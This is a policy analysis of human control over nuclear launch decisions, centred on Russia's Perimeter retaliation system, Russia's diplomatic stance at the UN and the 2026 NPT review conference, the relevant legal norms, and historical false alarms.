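| US command missiles (1963–1991) and airborne posts | The president or a successor | During or after the attack | Normal links or headquarters lost | Yes |
| Eisenhower's instructions | A senior commander | During or after the attack | Major attack, president out of reach | Yes |
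| British letters | The prime minister, or the captain if the letter says so | On taking office, or after the attack if the captain decides | Captain completes checks and concludes that Britain has been devastated | Yes |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Kim | In advance | An attack endangers the command system | Very probably |
| North Korea's 2026 constitution | The command body, if Kim delegates | Not stated | None stated | Not stated |
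| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode (proposal) | The president | In peacetime, then by switching it on in a crisis | The system detects incoming weapons | No |

Delegation leaves the decision to someone who can see what has happened. It also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. Deciding in advance avoids that risk, but the leader has to choose without knowing the circumstances. A prime minister writing instructions in the first days of office cannot know which country will attack, or whether retaliation would still serve any purpose.

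Either method can use a machine to carry out the launch. Both superpowers have automated parts of nuclear command since the Cold War, including the transmission of launch orders, according to a SIPRI (2024) paper on nuclear weapons and AI. ERCS was automated in this way but could not start a launch. In Perimeter's automatic mode, the machine would issue the order instead of the officer.

Having an officer involved does not guarantee that the officer has any say over the launch, though. If 38 North's reading of the 2022 law is right, North Korean commanders would pass on Kim's order without reassessing it.

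## What has Russia said, and declined to say, about human control?

Russia has not joined any of the international pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear use. In spring 2026 it gave its own assurance in a report to the other NPT parties. Within weeks, its diplomats were objecting to language on human control in the document the parties were negotiating.

### The president decides

Russia publishes its nuclear doctrine as a short paper called the Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence. Vladimir Putin approved one version in June 2020 and a revised one in November 2024. Under both, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither version explains who would decide if the president were dead or mentions Perimeter.

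The doctrine addresses the danger of a decapitating strike by allowing Russia to use nuclear weapons after an attack on state or military sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. A command bunker would presumably count as such a site. This provision warns potential attackers, but it leaves open how the launch order would go out if the attack succeeded.

Reserving the decision to the president mainly prevents other people from starting a nuclear war, such as a general acting on his own initiative or an ally with Russian weapons on his territory. It does not necessarily rule out automation, because a president could make the decision by switching on a machine.

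### An assurance in Russia's own words

Before the NPT review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, Russia submitted a national report on how it carries out the treaty. The passage on nuclear decisions appears in *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on that report.

Russia began by restating that the president decides. It then wrote that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by the country's highest military and political leaders. It added that this approach "remains an absolute constant" against a background of technological progress. The commentary *Messages from Moscow* says Russia had apparently never said this before, and treats it as good news, comparable to the pledges of 2022 and 2024.

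The statement is the nearest thing to a human-control pledge that Moscow is known to have published. Its words "decisive" and "judgment" are arguably stronger than the "oversight" that the General Assembly asked for, because judgment suggests a person who weighs the evidence and could decide either way. Still, Russia was describing its practice, and only the word "constant" suggests a promise to continue it. Russia also didn't specify which actions need a human, and "the field of nuclear weapons" could cover anything from guarding warheads to firing them.

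"Control" is ambiguous here too. Elsewhere in the report, Russia wrote that control over its nuclear weapons is always centralised and "is not transferred to anyone". Russia was answering critics who suspect that it broke the treaty by stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus, so "control" there means that Russia, not Belarus, holds the weapons. If the "strict control" of the leadership has the same meaning, Russia has said only that its leaders remain in charge of the arsenal. That would be true even of a fully automatic system, as long as nobody else could switch it on.

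The previous December, in Resolution 80/23, the General Assembly had urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming human control over any command system that uses AI. Russia voted against it, but within five months published something fairly close to what the Assembly wanted. Russia chose the wording without input from other governments.

### What military authors write

Russian specialists have discussed AI and nuclear weapons in more detail than the government has. Oleg Shakirov surveyed their work in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), published by the European Leadership Network, a London think tank. He used military journals to cover early warning, the command of nuclear forces and the auxiliary functions of managing them, and international relations journals to cover strategic stability and arms control. The same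 authors only occasionally write for both.

Shakirov found that the military authors largely insist on keeping a human in the control loop. This is useful evidence of professional opinion, since such authors are closer to the forces than most diplomats are, but it isn't evidence of policy. An article in a military journal commits only its author, and the General Staff does not publish its requirements for launch equipment.

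These authors would not necessarily object to Perimeter. An officer might distrust a neural network, whose errors are hard to foresee, yet accept fixed rules like Perimeter's. Viktor Khalin, the retired general who led Perimeter's modernisation, wrote about its automatic mode with evident approval, though he too was writing as an individual.

The survey also found that the debate lacks a common vocabulary, which according to the European Leadership Network complicates discussions both within and between countries. Shakirov suggested that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states add AI terms to the glossary of nuclear terms they already share. When Russia complained in 2025 that nobody had defined the key concepts, it was raising a problem that an independent specialist had pointed out two years earlier.

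The other concerns conventional weapons. Some Russian authors worry that an enemy could use AI-enabled drones against nuclear forces or their command posts. To someone with that worry, a promise about who decides to launch addresses only part of the problem, because the other side's conventional weapons might destroy the means to launch before anyone could use them.

### Human control of other weapons

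Russia has said much more about human control in talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have held these talks in Geneva for years, in a group of experts set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

Konstantin Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, set out the Russian position to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Vorontsov, a deputy director of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, called human control an important limitation on weapons that use AI. But he said each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, and that "direct control should not be the only option".

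Vorontsov didn't define indirect control. Elsewhere in the speech, he listed existing limits on such weapons, including the decisions of the person who plans an operation and creates the scenarios for a weapon's use. On this view, a human can exercise control in advance by setting the conditions in which a machine may act. A leader who switched Perimeter to automatic mode would be doing much the same. Vorontsov was speaking about military AI in general and did not apply the idea to nuclear launch, so his speech should not be read as a defence of Perimeter. But it does show that Russian officials may mean something quite loose when they accept "human control".

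Vorontsov also said that weapons using AI can be more accurate and efficient than human operators. The designers of the Soviet early-warning system had reasoned similarly. Vorontsov saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions, because existing humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks. He rejected the argument that principles of humanity or the public conscience are enough to justify new bans.

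Russia's votes have matched this position. In November 2024 it voted against a First Committee draft on lethal autonomous weapons, as it had the year before. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), Russia also opposed ten individual paragraphs, abstained on all the others put to a separate vote, and considered the draft's purpose unacceptable. A year later the committee approved a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia and the United States both opposed it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

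Russia wants these discussions to stay with the expert group in Geneva. Vorontsov praised the group for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and expected results from it by the end of 2026. He was also willing to discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission. Both bodies decide by consensus, so Russia can block a text it dislikes in either one.

Russia cannot do that at the international summits on military AI, which take place without it. Vorontsov did not name the summits, but his description fits the series that produced the Seoul Blueprint of 2024. He complained that a narrow circle of states reaches understandings "behind closed doors" and then asks everyone else to approve them. He also complained that expert bodies attached to the process had produced biased reports. He did not say whether the organisers had invited Russia.

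Russia rejects the whole summit process, so it would probably have stayed off the Blueprint's list of supporters even if the document had never mentioned nuclear weapons. Its absence from the list is therefore weak evidence of its view of the nuclear passage.

### The vote against Resolution 80/23

Resolution 80/23 offers better evidence because Russia was present and explained its position. Mexico presented the draft to the First Committee on 30 October 2025. Its delegate said that consultations had begun in July and that the text would cost nothing and create no new process or mechanism.

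The Russian delegate spoke later in the same meeting. The only readily available record is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), so the English wording may be unreliable, but his argument is clear. He said it was counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from strategic stability, the wider military balance that is supposed to leave neither side with a reason to strike first. He said states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any such discussion because it touches on extremely sensitive matters. He also called the initiative premature because governments had not agreed on what AI or human control is. Without agreed terms, he argued, any commitment would be speculative and "open a wide field to varied interpretations".

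The complaint about definitions has some merit. Even Switzerland, which voted for the draft, said the text did not take account of what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

But Russia's position is not very consistent. Three days earlier, Vorontsov had asked that each state be free to choose its own forms of human control over AI weapons, which would guarantee varied interpretations. Russia also published its 2026 assurance without waiting for agreement on what "decisive human involvement" means.

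The delegate also treated the draft as if it were only about AI. He did not respond to its opening demand for human control over all nuclear command systems, including those without AI, though that demand does not depend on agreed definitions of AI.

He also did not say whether humans control Russia's own launch decisions. He could have done so without supporting the draft, as India's delegate did. India abstained, partly because states lacked a common understanding of the concepts, a criticism similar to Russia's. But its delegate added that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, as the United Nations transcript records.

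The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Russia voted against it alongside Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a bulletin by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Three of those governments had written the 2022 human-control pledge, so a vote against the resolution was not necessarily a vote against human control. Russia's vote looked different because it had no such pledge to cite. When Australia explained its support for the draft, it mentioned the existing commitments of China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are all of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states except Russia.

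If Russia wanted nuclear-armed states to handle the subject among themselves, the obvious place was the regular meeting of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty. They met in Casablanca before the treaty's review conference. *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) cites diplomatic sources and reports no signs of progress from the meeting. It is not publicly known whether anyone there raised AI.

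Russia's national report makes a breakthrough in the group of nuclear-weapon states look unlikely. According to *Messages from Moscow*, Russia made clear that it would not pursue measures to reduce nuclear risk through the group, arguing that they could not deliver results in the present security environment. It said it would continue older arrangements, such as notifications and emergency communication lines. In October 2025 Russia had wanted nuclear-armed states to take the lead on nuclear AI, but by the following April it had ruled out pursuing risk-reduction measures in the only standing forum where it meets four of them.

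### The dispute at the 2026 review conference

The review conference was a harder test of Russia's position than the General Assembly. It adopts its final document by consensus, so no majority could impose wording on Russia. There was also wide interest in human control, which the Non-Aligned Movement, the New Agenda Coalition (a group of states that campaigns for disarmament) and Brazil had all raised in their working papers, as *Messages from Moscow* points out.

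Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, released a "zero draft" of the final document on 6 May, in the second week. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) calls this highly unusual. It gave delegations more than two weeks to argue over the wording.

In the zero draft, Do called for states to maintain effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. This wording is a paraphrase from the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, and the UN's summary of the conference also paraphrases the draft. Many delegations supported the call. Several wanted to go further and require nuclear-weapon states to keep decisions to use the weapons under effective human control at all times. Others thought the draft did not deal adequately with AI in nuclear command.

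The differences matter for Perimeter because a call for control over weapons "at all times" is broad but does not single out the moment of launch. The stronger proposal singled out that moment and named the states responsible. Neither version, as the Association reports them, was limited to AI, so both would have covered a launch system with 1980s electronics.

Do revised the draft four times. On the afternoon of Monday 18 May, as delegations worked through the second revision, he told them that they had reached only the sixth operative paragraph and had 85 to go, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), another automatic transcript. He asked them to stop repeating their positions and propose wording that everyone could accept.

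He circulated the third revision early on Thursday 21 May. According to NPT News in Review's *A Distinct Lack of Urgency as the World Burns* (2026), he no longer wanted improvements and asked delegations only to decide whether they could accept the text.

The fourth and last revision followed on Friday. It omitted the references to human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It also omitted a passage about the risks of new technologies, including interference with communications and with command and control, but kept a milder reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

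The UN's summary does not identify who objected. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official who compared the final drafts paragraph by paragraph, writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, also report that Russia objected, on the grounds that the language was unnecessary, and that Do then dropped it.

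These two accounts make it very likely that Russia objected. It is less certain that Russia was the only state to object, because only Rauf says so. His claim is plausible, since the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states had all made human-control pledges and would have looked foolish opposing the same idea in New York. But in negotiations by consensus, one objection is enough to block a sentence, so any of the four that also disliked it could have kept quiet and let Russia take the blame.

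Rauf's account leaves open when and how the language was deleted. He mentions the deletion when he describes the final draft, which suggests that some of the language survived until 21 May, but the UN compares only the first and last versions, so its comparison cannot confirm this. He also writes that Russia insisted on wording so hedged that it meant nothing. Perhaps Russia first tried to weaken the language, and Do dropped it when the weaker version satisfied nobody.

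The argument that a commitment was "unnecessary" was new. In October Russia had called a text on human control premature. It is odd to make both objections, but they are consistent if Moscow believes that its own practice is settled and needs no international endorsement, while the common definitions are not yet ready to sign. The national report's phrase "absolute constant" fits that reading well. If so, *Messages from Moscow* was too hopeful in seeing the assurance as a possible basis for agreement, since Russia could treat it as a reason why no agreement was needed.

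Do cut much besides human control. In the last drafts he removed almost anything that a determined delegation would not accept. He deleted a paragraph on nuclear sharing, under which American nuclear weapons are stationed in Europe, after several NATO members asked him to. He also removed references to North Korea. Elbahtimy noted in *One Day To Go* that the third revision dropped every mention of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which had expired in February.

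The conference failed over Iran, so the deletion did not decide anything. The last draft still had brackets, marking disagreement, around a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. NPT News in Review's *Let Us Not Await the Ashes* (2026) describes a day of consultations on 22 May, after which Do announced no consensus. He never put the document to the conference for adoption.

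Russia regretted the lack of consensus on the last draft. In its closing statement, which Rauf quotes, it called the text "a serious compromise reflecting a delicate and well-calibrated balance". The United States said that it too had been prepared to join a consensus, according to the United Nations. Washington had helped write the 2022 pledge, but it was evidently willing to accept a final document that left out human control.

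### Possible reasons for Russia's reluctance

Russian officials have openly objected to the choice of forum. They prefer consensus-based bodies for military AI in general and want nuclear-armed states to lead on nuclear AI. This accounts for Russia's absence from the summits and for much of its explanation in October 2025. It does less to explain Russia's position at the review conference, where Russia had a veto and all five recognised nuclear-weapon states were present. Moscow may still have thought the conference the wrong place, because non-nuclear states far outnumber the five there. But Russia also turned down risk reduction among the five, which it is unlikely to have done if its only objection was to the forum.

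Russia's distrust of transparency is equally well documented. In its national report, Russia wrote that it does not see transparency "in terms of absolute values", and that automatically increasing it would not necessarily reduce strategic risks. According to *Messages from Moscow*, Russia warned that an ill-considered policy could increase them. On 18 May its delegate tried to amend a paragraph that tied transparency and verification to nuclear disarmament. According to the United Nations transcript, he wanted these principles to apply to every obligation in the treaty. This change would have reduced the pressure on the nuclear-weapon states in particular.

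This distrust gave Russia a real reason to oppose Resolution 80/23, which called for published policies. It explains Russia's position in May 2026 less well, because by all accounts the language in the NPT draft required human control but did not ask any state to disclose how it ensured that control.

A third possibility is that Moscow wants potential attackers to stay uncertain. Russia's doctrine lists unpredictability about the scale, time and place of a nuclear response among the principles of deterrence, though applying that principle to human control is an inference. A firm public promise that retaliation always requires a living officer might lead an attacker to hope it could kill that officer, cut him off or frighten him into doing nothing. Moscow's silence about Khalin's articles fits this explanation.

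However, Russia has volunteered an assurance that human judgment is decisive, which a government that wanted its enemies to fear a machine would not normally do. The assurance may be vague enough to reassure diplomats without telling military planners anything useful, but no Russian official has said that this was the aim.

Russia may be saving a human-control pledge for a larger deal with Washington, though this motive is harder to establish. It has linked the issues, insisting that nuclear AI should be treated as part of strategic stability and that risk reduction depends on the wider security environment. But no published account describes Russia offering such a pledge in return for anything, at the review conference or elsewhere.

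The politics of the conference also count against this explanation. In VCDNP's *P-5 Perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a preview from a research centre in Vienna, Nikolai Sokov wrote that wars against Iran and the end of New START had let Russian diplomats speak with more confidence. They appeared to see a chance to win support across the Global South. Accepting the language on human control would have been an easy way to please those states, many of which had asked for it. Russia objected anyway, which suggests that it cared about the wording itself.

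The remaining explanation is Perimeter. No Russian official is known to have linked the system to the country's position on human control, so this explanation is entirely inference. It is a natural inference, because any rule covering all nuclear command systems would raise awkward questions about the automatic mode that Khalin described.

But Russia behaves in much the same way where Perimeter is not at stake. It resists new rules on conventional autonomous weapons. At the review conference, according to Rauf, it also contested language on eliminating nuclear arsenals, the norm against nuclear testing and the humanitarian consequences of nuclear use. The pledges also come without inspections, so Russia could have signed one, declared that its leaders control Perimeter and left the system unchanged.

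Russia's record looks more like a general refusal to let other states define its nuclear obligations, combined with distrust of transparency. Perimeter may have been another reason. If the General Staff had told diplomats to avoid any text that might affect the system, Russia's actions in 2025 and 2026 would have looked the same to outsiders. Stronger evidence of Perimeter's influence would be Russia accepting a promise limited to AI while refusing one that also covered older automation. Resolution 80/23 covered both, so Russia's vote against it cannot show which part it objected to more.

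## Does semi-automatic retaliation already breach the norm?

Russia endorsed none of the shared texts on human control, so Perimeter cannot breach them in law. But governments also criticise one another for breaking political promises, and for conduct they consider unacceptable whether or not the offender agreed to a rule. By those looser standards, Perimeter does well if officers make the final decision. If Russia's leaders switched it to automatic mode, it would fall short of at least one of the texts and arguably several.

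### Can Russia break a rule it never accepted?

A state breaches international law only if it violates a treaty it has joined or a rule of customary law. Customary law develops when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Russia has joined no treaty that requires a human to decide on a nuclear launch. A customary rule is also hard to find, because governments began pledging to keep human control only in 2022, and they did so as a political commitment.

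Resolution 80/23 does not supply the missing legal rule. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that a long series of General Assembly resolutions against nuclear weapons had not established a legal ban, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 is open to the same objection, because six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the draft in committee.

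The Soviet Union did accept one related duty in a 1971 agreement with the United States, in which each government undertook to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But each has to improve them only "as it deems necessary", so Moscow decides for itself whether its safeguards need improving.

A government can also bind itself by a public statement. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had done so when its leaders announced that they would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Russia's 2026 assurance about "decisive human involvement and judgment" is much vaguer and mostly describes existing practice, so a court would probably not treat it as binding. The assurance matters more politically, because Russia drew attention to the national report containing it in an address to the review conference and cannot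 easily disown it. If Russian leaders were found to have handed retaliation over to a machine, the other parties could fairly accuse Russia of breaking its word.

Other states can hold Russia to a standard without its consent. Much of the world condemned India and Pakistan for testing nuclear weapons in 1998, even though neither had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests. Russia accepts the part of the human control standard that makes a human responsible, but resists attempts to specify what that human has to do. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* includes a comment Russia made to the United Nations in December 2024. In it, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. Russia also opposed putting "meaningful human control"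 and similar phrases into international agreements, because they have no clear legal definition.

### What the laws of war add

The laws of war bind Russia regardless of its position on the pledges. They require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but they contain no explicit rule that a human must launch a weapon.

Some governments think these duties imply human control. In talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan argued that compliance with humanitarian law depends on "meaningful human control over such weapons at all stages and times", as Human Rights Watch (2021) reported. Austria called for early negotiations on a treaty to ensure such control over critical functions. Neither was discussing nuclear launch, and Austria would have had less need for a new treaty if existing law had clearly required human control.

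Automatic mode is probably hardest to reconcile with the duty to take precautions. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A circuit that checks for explosions and lost communications could not detect either. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, even if a human ordered the launch, and nuclear-armed states have disputed how far the protocol's rules apply to nuclear weapons.

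The UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence. France, the United Kingdom and the United States accepted that limit in their 2022 working paper, which said that states should consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence". Retaliation for an attack that never happened would fall outside that limit. The violation would be the strike itself, however, and it would be just as serious if an officer had ordered it. The law is less clear about retaliation for a real attack. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether nuclear use would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake, which is the situation Perimeter was built for. The laws of war therefore give a state good reasons to have a person check the facts, but they do not make an automatic mode unlawful in itself.

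### Testing Perimeter against each text

In automated mode, officers at the reserve command post decide whether to send the launch order, while in automatic mode the equipment would send it by itself. In both modes, surviving silo missiles launch without any action by their crews.

Viktor Khalin, who took part in the modernisation, has said that the system can work automatically, but there is no public evidence that Russia's leaders have ever used that mode. An automatic mode that stays off does not break a government's promise to maintain human control, because the government still has control. The results below therefore apply only when the mode is in use.

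The Lima statement of 2024 is the easiest to satisfy, because Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A system whose officers are free to refuse to launch clearly satisfies it. Automatic mode satisfies it only if the leaders' earlier choice to switch that mode on counts as the decision. What happens at the silos doesn't breach the statement, because the missiles there only carry out a decision made elsewhere.

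The 2022 formula requires humans to control and take part in every action critical to informing and executing the launch decision. Automated mode meets this requirement if people still assess the warning before the leaders send the preliminary command. Automatic mode does not, because sending the launch order is surely a critical action and nobody would take part in it. If switching the system on counted as the leaders taking part, the word "executing" would add almost nothing to the formula.

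The silos are harder to judge under that formula. A missile's lift-off is clearly a critical action, and nobody at the silo takes part in it. But American officers in an airborne command post can also launch Minuteman missiles without the missiles' own crews, and the United States, which helped write the formula, presumably did not mean to rule that out. If one human act elsewhere is enough, a launch from Perimeter's silos satisfies the formula if an officer sent the order, but not if a machine did.

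American policy has since become a little stricter. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, quoted by the Arms Control Association, Congress said that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That phrase covers an officer turning a key but not a sensor closing a circuit. In its 2026 national report, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, without limiting this to critical actions.

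In June 2022, the British government promised that, regardless of how it used AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". Perimeter's automated mode would not meet a literal reading of this promise, because the politicians would be dead or out of reach and officers would decide. Britain's letters to submarine captains would not meet it either, unless a dead prime minister's instructions count as political control. If they do, a Russian president's preliminary command presumably counts too.

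In the first paragraph of Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems of every kind. Automated mode meets that demand. Automatic mode might meet it if officers were still in the bunker and could stop the sequence, because having a human on the loop might be enough for "oversight". Otherwise nobody would be overseeing the system when it launched, since one of the usual launch conditions is that contact with the leaders has been lost.

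The second paragraph of the resolution covers only systems that integrate AI. The RSIS commentary on it used "AI" only for systems trained on data, which would exclude Perimeter, since as far as anyone knows it follows fixed rules. Saltini's policy brief *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) uses the term more broadly. It describes "rule-based AI" as part of nuclear command since the Cold War, for example in missile targeting and the logistics of launch orders, but distinguishes it sharply from deep learning because the risks are so different. In this broader sense, a circuit that sends an order when its sensors agree might count as AI. Perimeter's automatic mode would then come close to what the Assembly wanted states to rule out, a system that can "autonomously initiate decisions". Moscow could still answer that a president had initiated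 the decision by switching the system on.

Of these promises, Russia could break only its own. "Decisive human involvement and judgment" describes the role of the officers in the bunker well enough, if they really are free to refuse. For automatic mode, Russia could say that the decisive judgment was the president's. But in the translation in *Messages from Moscow*, Russia ensures human judgment "on an ongoing basis", which hardly fits a single choice made before the attack. That translation also refers to strict "control" by the country's leaders, or "oversight" in the Arms Control Association's machine translation, and leaders who have already been killed can exercise neither.

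| Text | Which machines? | Which steps? | Automated mode | Automatic mode, if in use | Silo launch without crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 formula | Any | Informing and executing, and by implication deciding | Passes if people assess the warning | Fails | Passes if an officer sent the order |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Mainly AI | Same as the 2022 formula | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
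| Lima statement, 2024 | Any, as worded | The decision | Passes | Passes only if switching it on counts as the decision | Not covered |
| Resolution 80/23, first paragraph | Any, on the wider reading | The whole command system | Passes | Probably fails unless someone can stop it | Passes if an officer sent the order |
| Resolution 80/23, second paragraph, if AI means trained systems | Trained AI only | The whole command system | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
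| Resolution 80/23, second paragraph, if AI includes fixed rules | Trained AI and fixed rules | The whole command system | Passes | Disputed | Passes if an officer sent the order |
| Russia's assurance, 2026 | Any | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Passes if officers may refuse | Disputed | Not specified |

If the norm of human control applies only to trained AI, no part of Perimeter breaches it. If the norm covers all automation but only the decision to launch, whether Perimeter breaches it depends on when that decision is made. Automatic mode clearly breaches the norm only if the norm covers both older automation without AI and the carrying out of the launch order, and Russia has not accepted a norm that broad.

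### Is switching the system on enough?

There is a good case that leaders who authorise retaliation in advance have kept control of it. They know the conditions for launch, and no launch can happen unless they choose to authorise it. A British prime minister's letter of last resort to submarine commanders works on the same principle. Perimeter's automated mode does too, because officers at the reserve post have no authority to launch until the leaders grant it. Anyone who says that prior authorisation is not a decision must also condemn these arrangements.

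Under the 1985 proposal for an automatic mode, Podvig explains, Soviet leaders would have switched it on only in a "threatening period", presumably by sending the preliminary command when a crisis began instead of waiting for an alarm. Leaders in a crisis know who the likely enemy is and what the dispute is about, unlike a new prime minister writing to submarine captains.

But a crisis can last for weeks. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the supreme commander would probably give the reserve post its authority "at a fairly early stage of the conflict", and much can change after that. The sensors would detect explosions and the communications equipment would detect silence, but neither could distinguish an attack from an accident, identify an attacker the leaders had not anticipated, or take account of a ceasefire agreed an hour earlier. Soviet leaders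 might have chosen not to retaliate for a single nuclear explosion, but in automatic mode they would have had to build that exception into the launch conditions beforehand.

Cancelling the authorisation is an even bigger problem. The leaders can presumably switch the system off while the lines to the bunker work. Once the lines fail, which is itself one of the conditions for a launch, nobody outside the bunker can switch it off. Soviet planners dropped a design that would have launched unless someone stopped it, over a similar fear that nobody might be able to halt the sequence.

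Switching on automatic mode is a human decision, but it commits the leaders to accepting whatever the sensors later report. How much control they keep depends on how specific the conditions are, how recently they approved them, and whether anyone can still cancel. A launch ten minutes after the leaders switched the system on, following dozens of explosions, would be similar to an ordinary order that somebody else carried out. It would be very different from a launch in the third week of a war, after one explosion and a broken cable, even though the leaders had authorised both in the same way.

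### Does it matter who turns the key?

Podvig argues that the officer's red light could just as well be wired to the lock. This argument holds if the officer never questions the light. In past false alarms, some officers questioned what they saw, while others followed their procedures regardless.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault caused an automatically generated order to go on combat alert to be sent to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, from the central command post down to the missile divisions. According to Podvig's retelling of Yarynich's book, only one division obeyed the order.

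Accounts of this incident, including Podvig's 2026 post, often call the order a preliminary command. A footnote in his 2025 paper explains that Yarynich used the term in a different sense. The order raised the alert level, as the military would in a crisis, but did not make it possible to transmit a launch order. The incident therefore does not show that a preliminary command was once sent without the country's leaders, and the officers who ignored the order were not refusing to launch anything.

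It is still some of the best evidence that Soviet officers did not simply act on what their equipment indicated. But it was peacetime, nothing else suggested a war, and they could presumably telephone one another. A crew sealed inside a mountain, with its instruments registering explosions and its lines to Moscow dead, would have none of those advantages.

The false alarm of September 1983 is far better known. A computer processing satellite data reported an American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more, together triggering a "missile attack" warning. The crew at the satellite command centre checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Stanislav Petrov nevertheless told the next command centre that he judged the alarm false. The visual picture did not confirm the launches, but he also relied on things that were not in the data. He thought a surprise attack unlikely,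 did not believe the Americans would start a war with so few missiles, and knew that the system was new and made mistakes. A commission later reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig thinks Petrov deserves praise but doubts that he saved the world. In a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he points out that at least three higher levels would have assessed the alarm: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, which alone could act on it. Even if all of them had believed it, they and the political leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command, and no missile would have flown without nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig called it certain in that post that somebody would have recognised the alarm as false, but by 2025 he was calling it likely. The evidence supports little more than that, since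 nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

American officers handled a false alarm less well in June 1980. Podvig reconstructed it from declassified documents in another post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). A faulty 47-cent computer chip was inserting the digit 2 at random into messages from NORAD, the North American aerospace defence command, to other command centres. Early on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Although the satellites and radars had detected nothing, Strategic Air Command sent its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft with orders to start the engines. Twenty-four minutes after the first reading, the duty officer at the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the call that brings in the president. An airborne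 command post then took off in the Pacific.

According to a Senate report, all the command posts were by then convinced the data were wrong. The fault returned three days later, after NORAD had put its computers back into the same configuration to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command sent the crews to their aircraft again.

Podvig concludes from this that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Nobody in 1980 came close to launching a missile, though, and most of what the officers did was easy to reverse. But they could not stop early. Even though they disbelieved the display, they kept following procedures that assumed it might be right, because their checklists, as Podvig notes, had no option like "I don't trust this thing". If the officers at Kosvinsky have a similar checklist, they may act as mechanically as he fears.

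### What a refusal is worth

The risk of a mistaken launch depends on the officers' willingness to refuse. As an illustration, not an estimate of the real risk, suppose that faults or misunderstandings cause the reserve post to receive false launch orders at some rate f. If the officers refuse a share q of these orders, mistaken launches happen at the rate f × (1 − q). Without the officers, every false order goes through, so the rate is f. Removing them therefore multiplies the rate of mistaken launches by 1/(1 − q).

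| Share of false orders refused (q) | Mistaken launches per 1,000 false orders, with officers | Effect of removing the officers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | No change |
| 0.1 | 900 | 1.1 times as many |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2 times as many |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 times as many |
| 29/30 (about 0.97) | 33 | 30 times as many |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100 times as many |

In the row with q = 0, the officer turns the key whenever the light comes on. This case supports Podvig's view, because removing such an officer changes nothing. The row for 29/30 uses the share of command centres that ignored the mistaken alert order, taking "about thirty" to mean thirty. That share is surely too optimistic for an isolated crew in a nuclear war.

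Adding officers may not prevent many more mistaken launches, because they watch the same instruments and have had the same training. Suppose there are three officers, each would refuse one false order in five, and a single refusal is enough to prevent the launch. If they judge independently, all three go along with a false order 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so removing them would roughly double the number of mistaken launches. If they always react alike, they stop only one false order in five, and removing them would raise the number by only a quarter. It is not publicly known whether one officer's refusal would be enough to prevent a launch.

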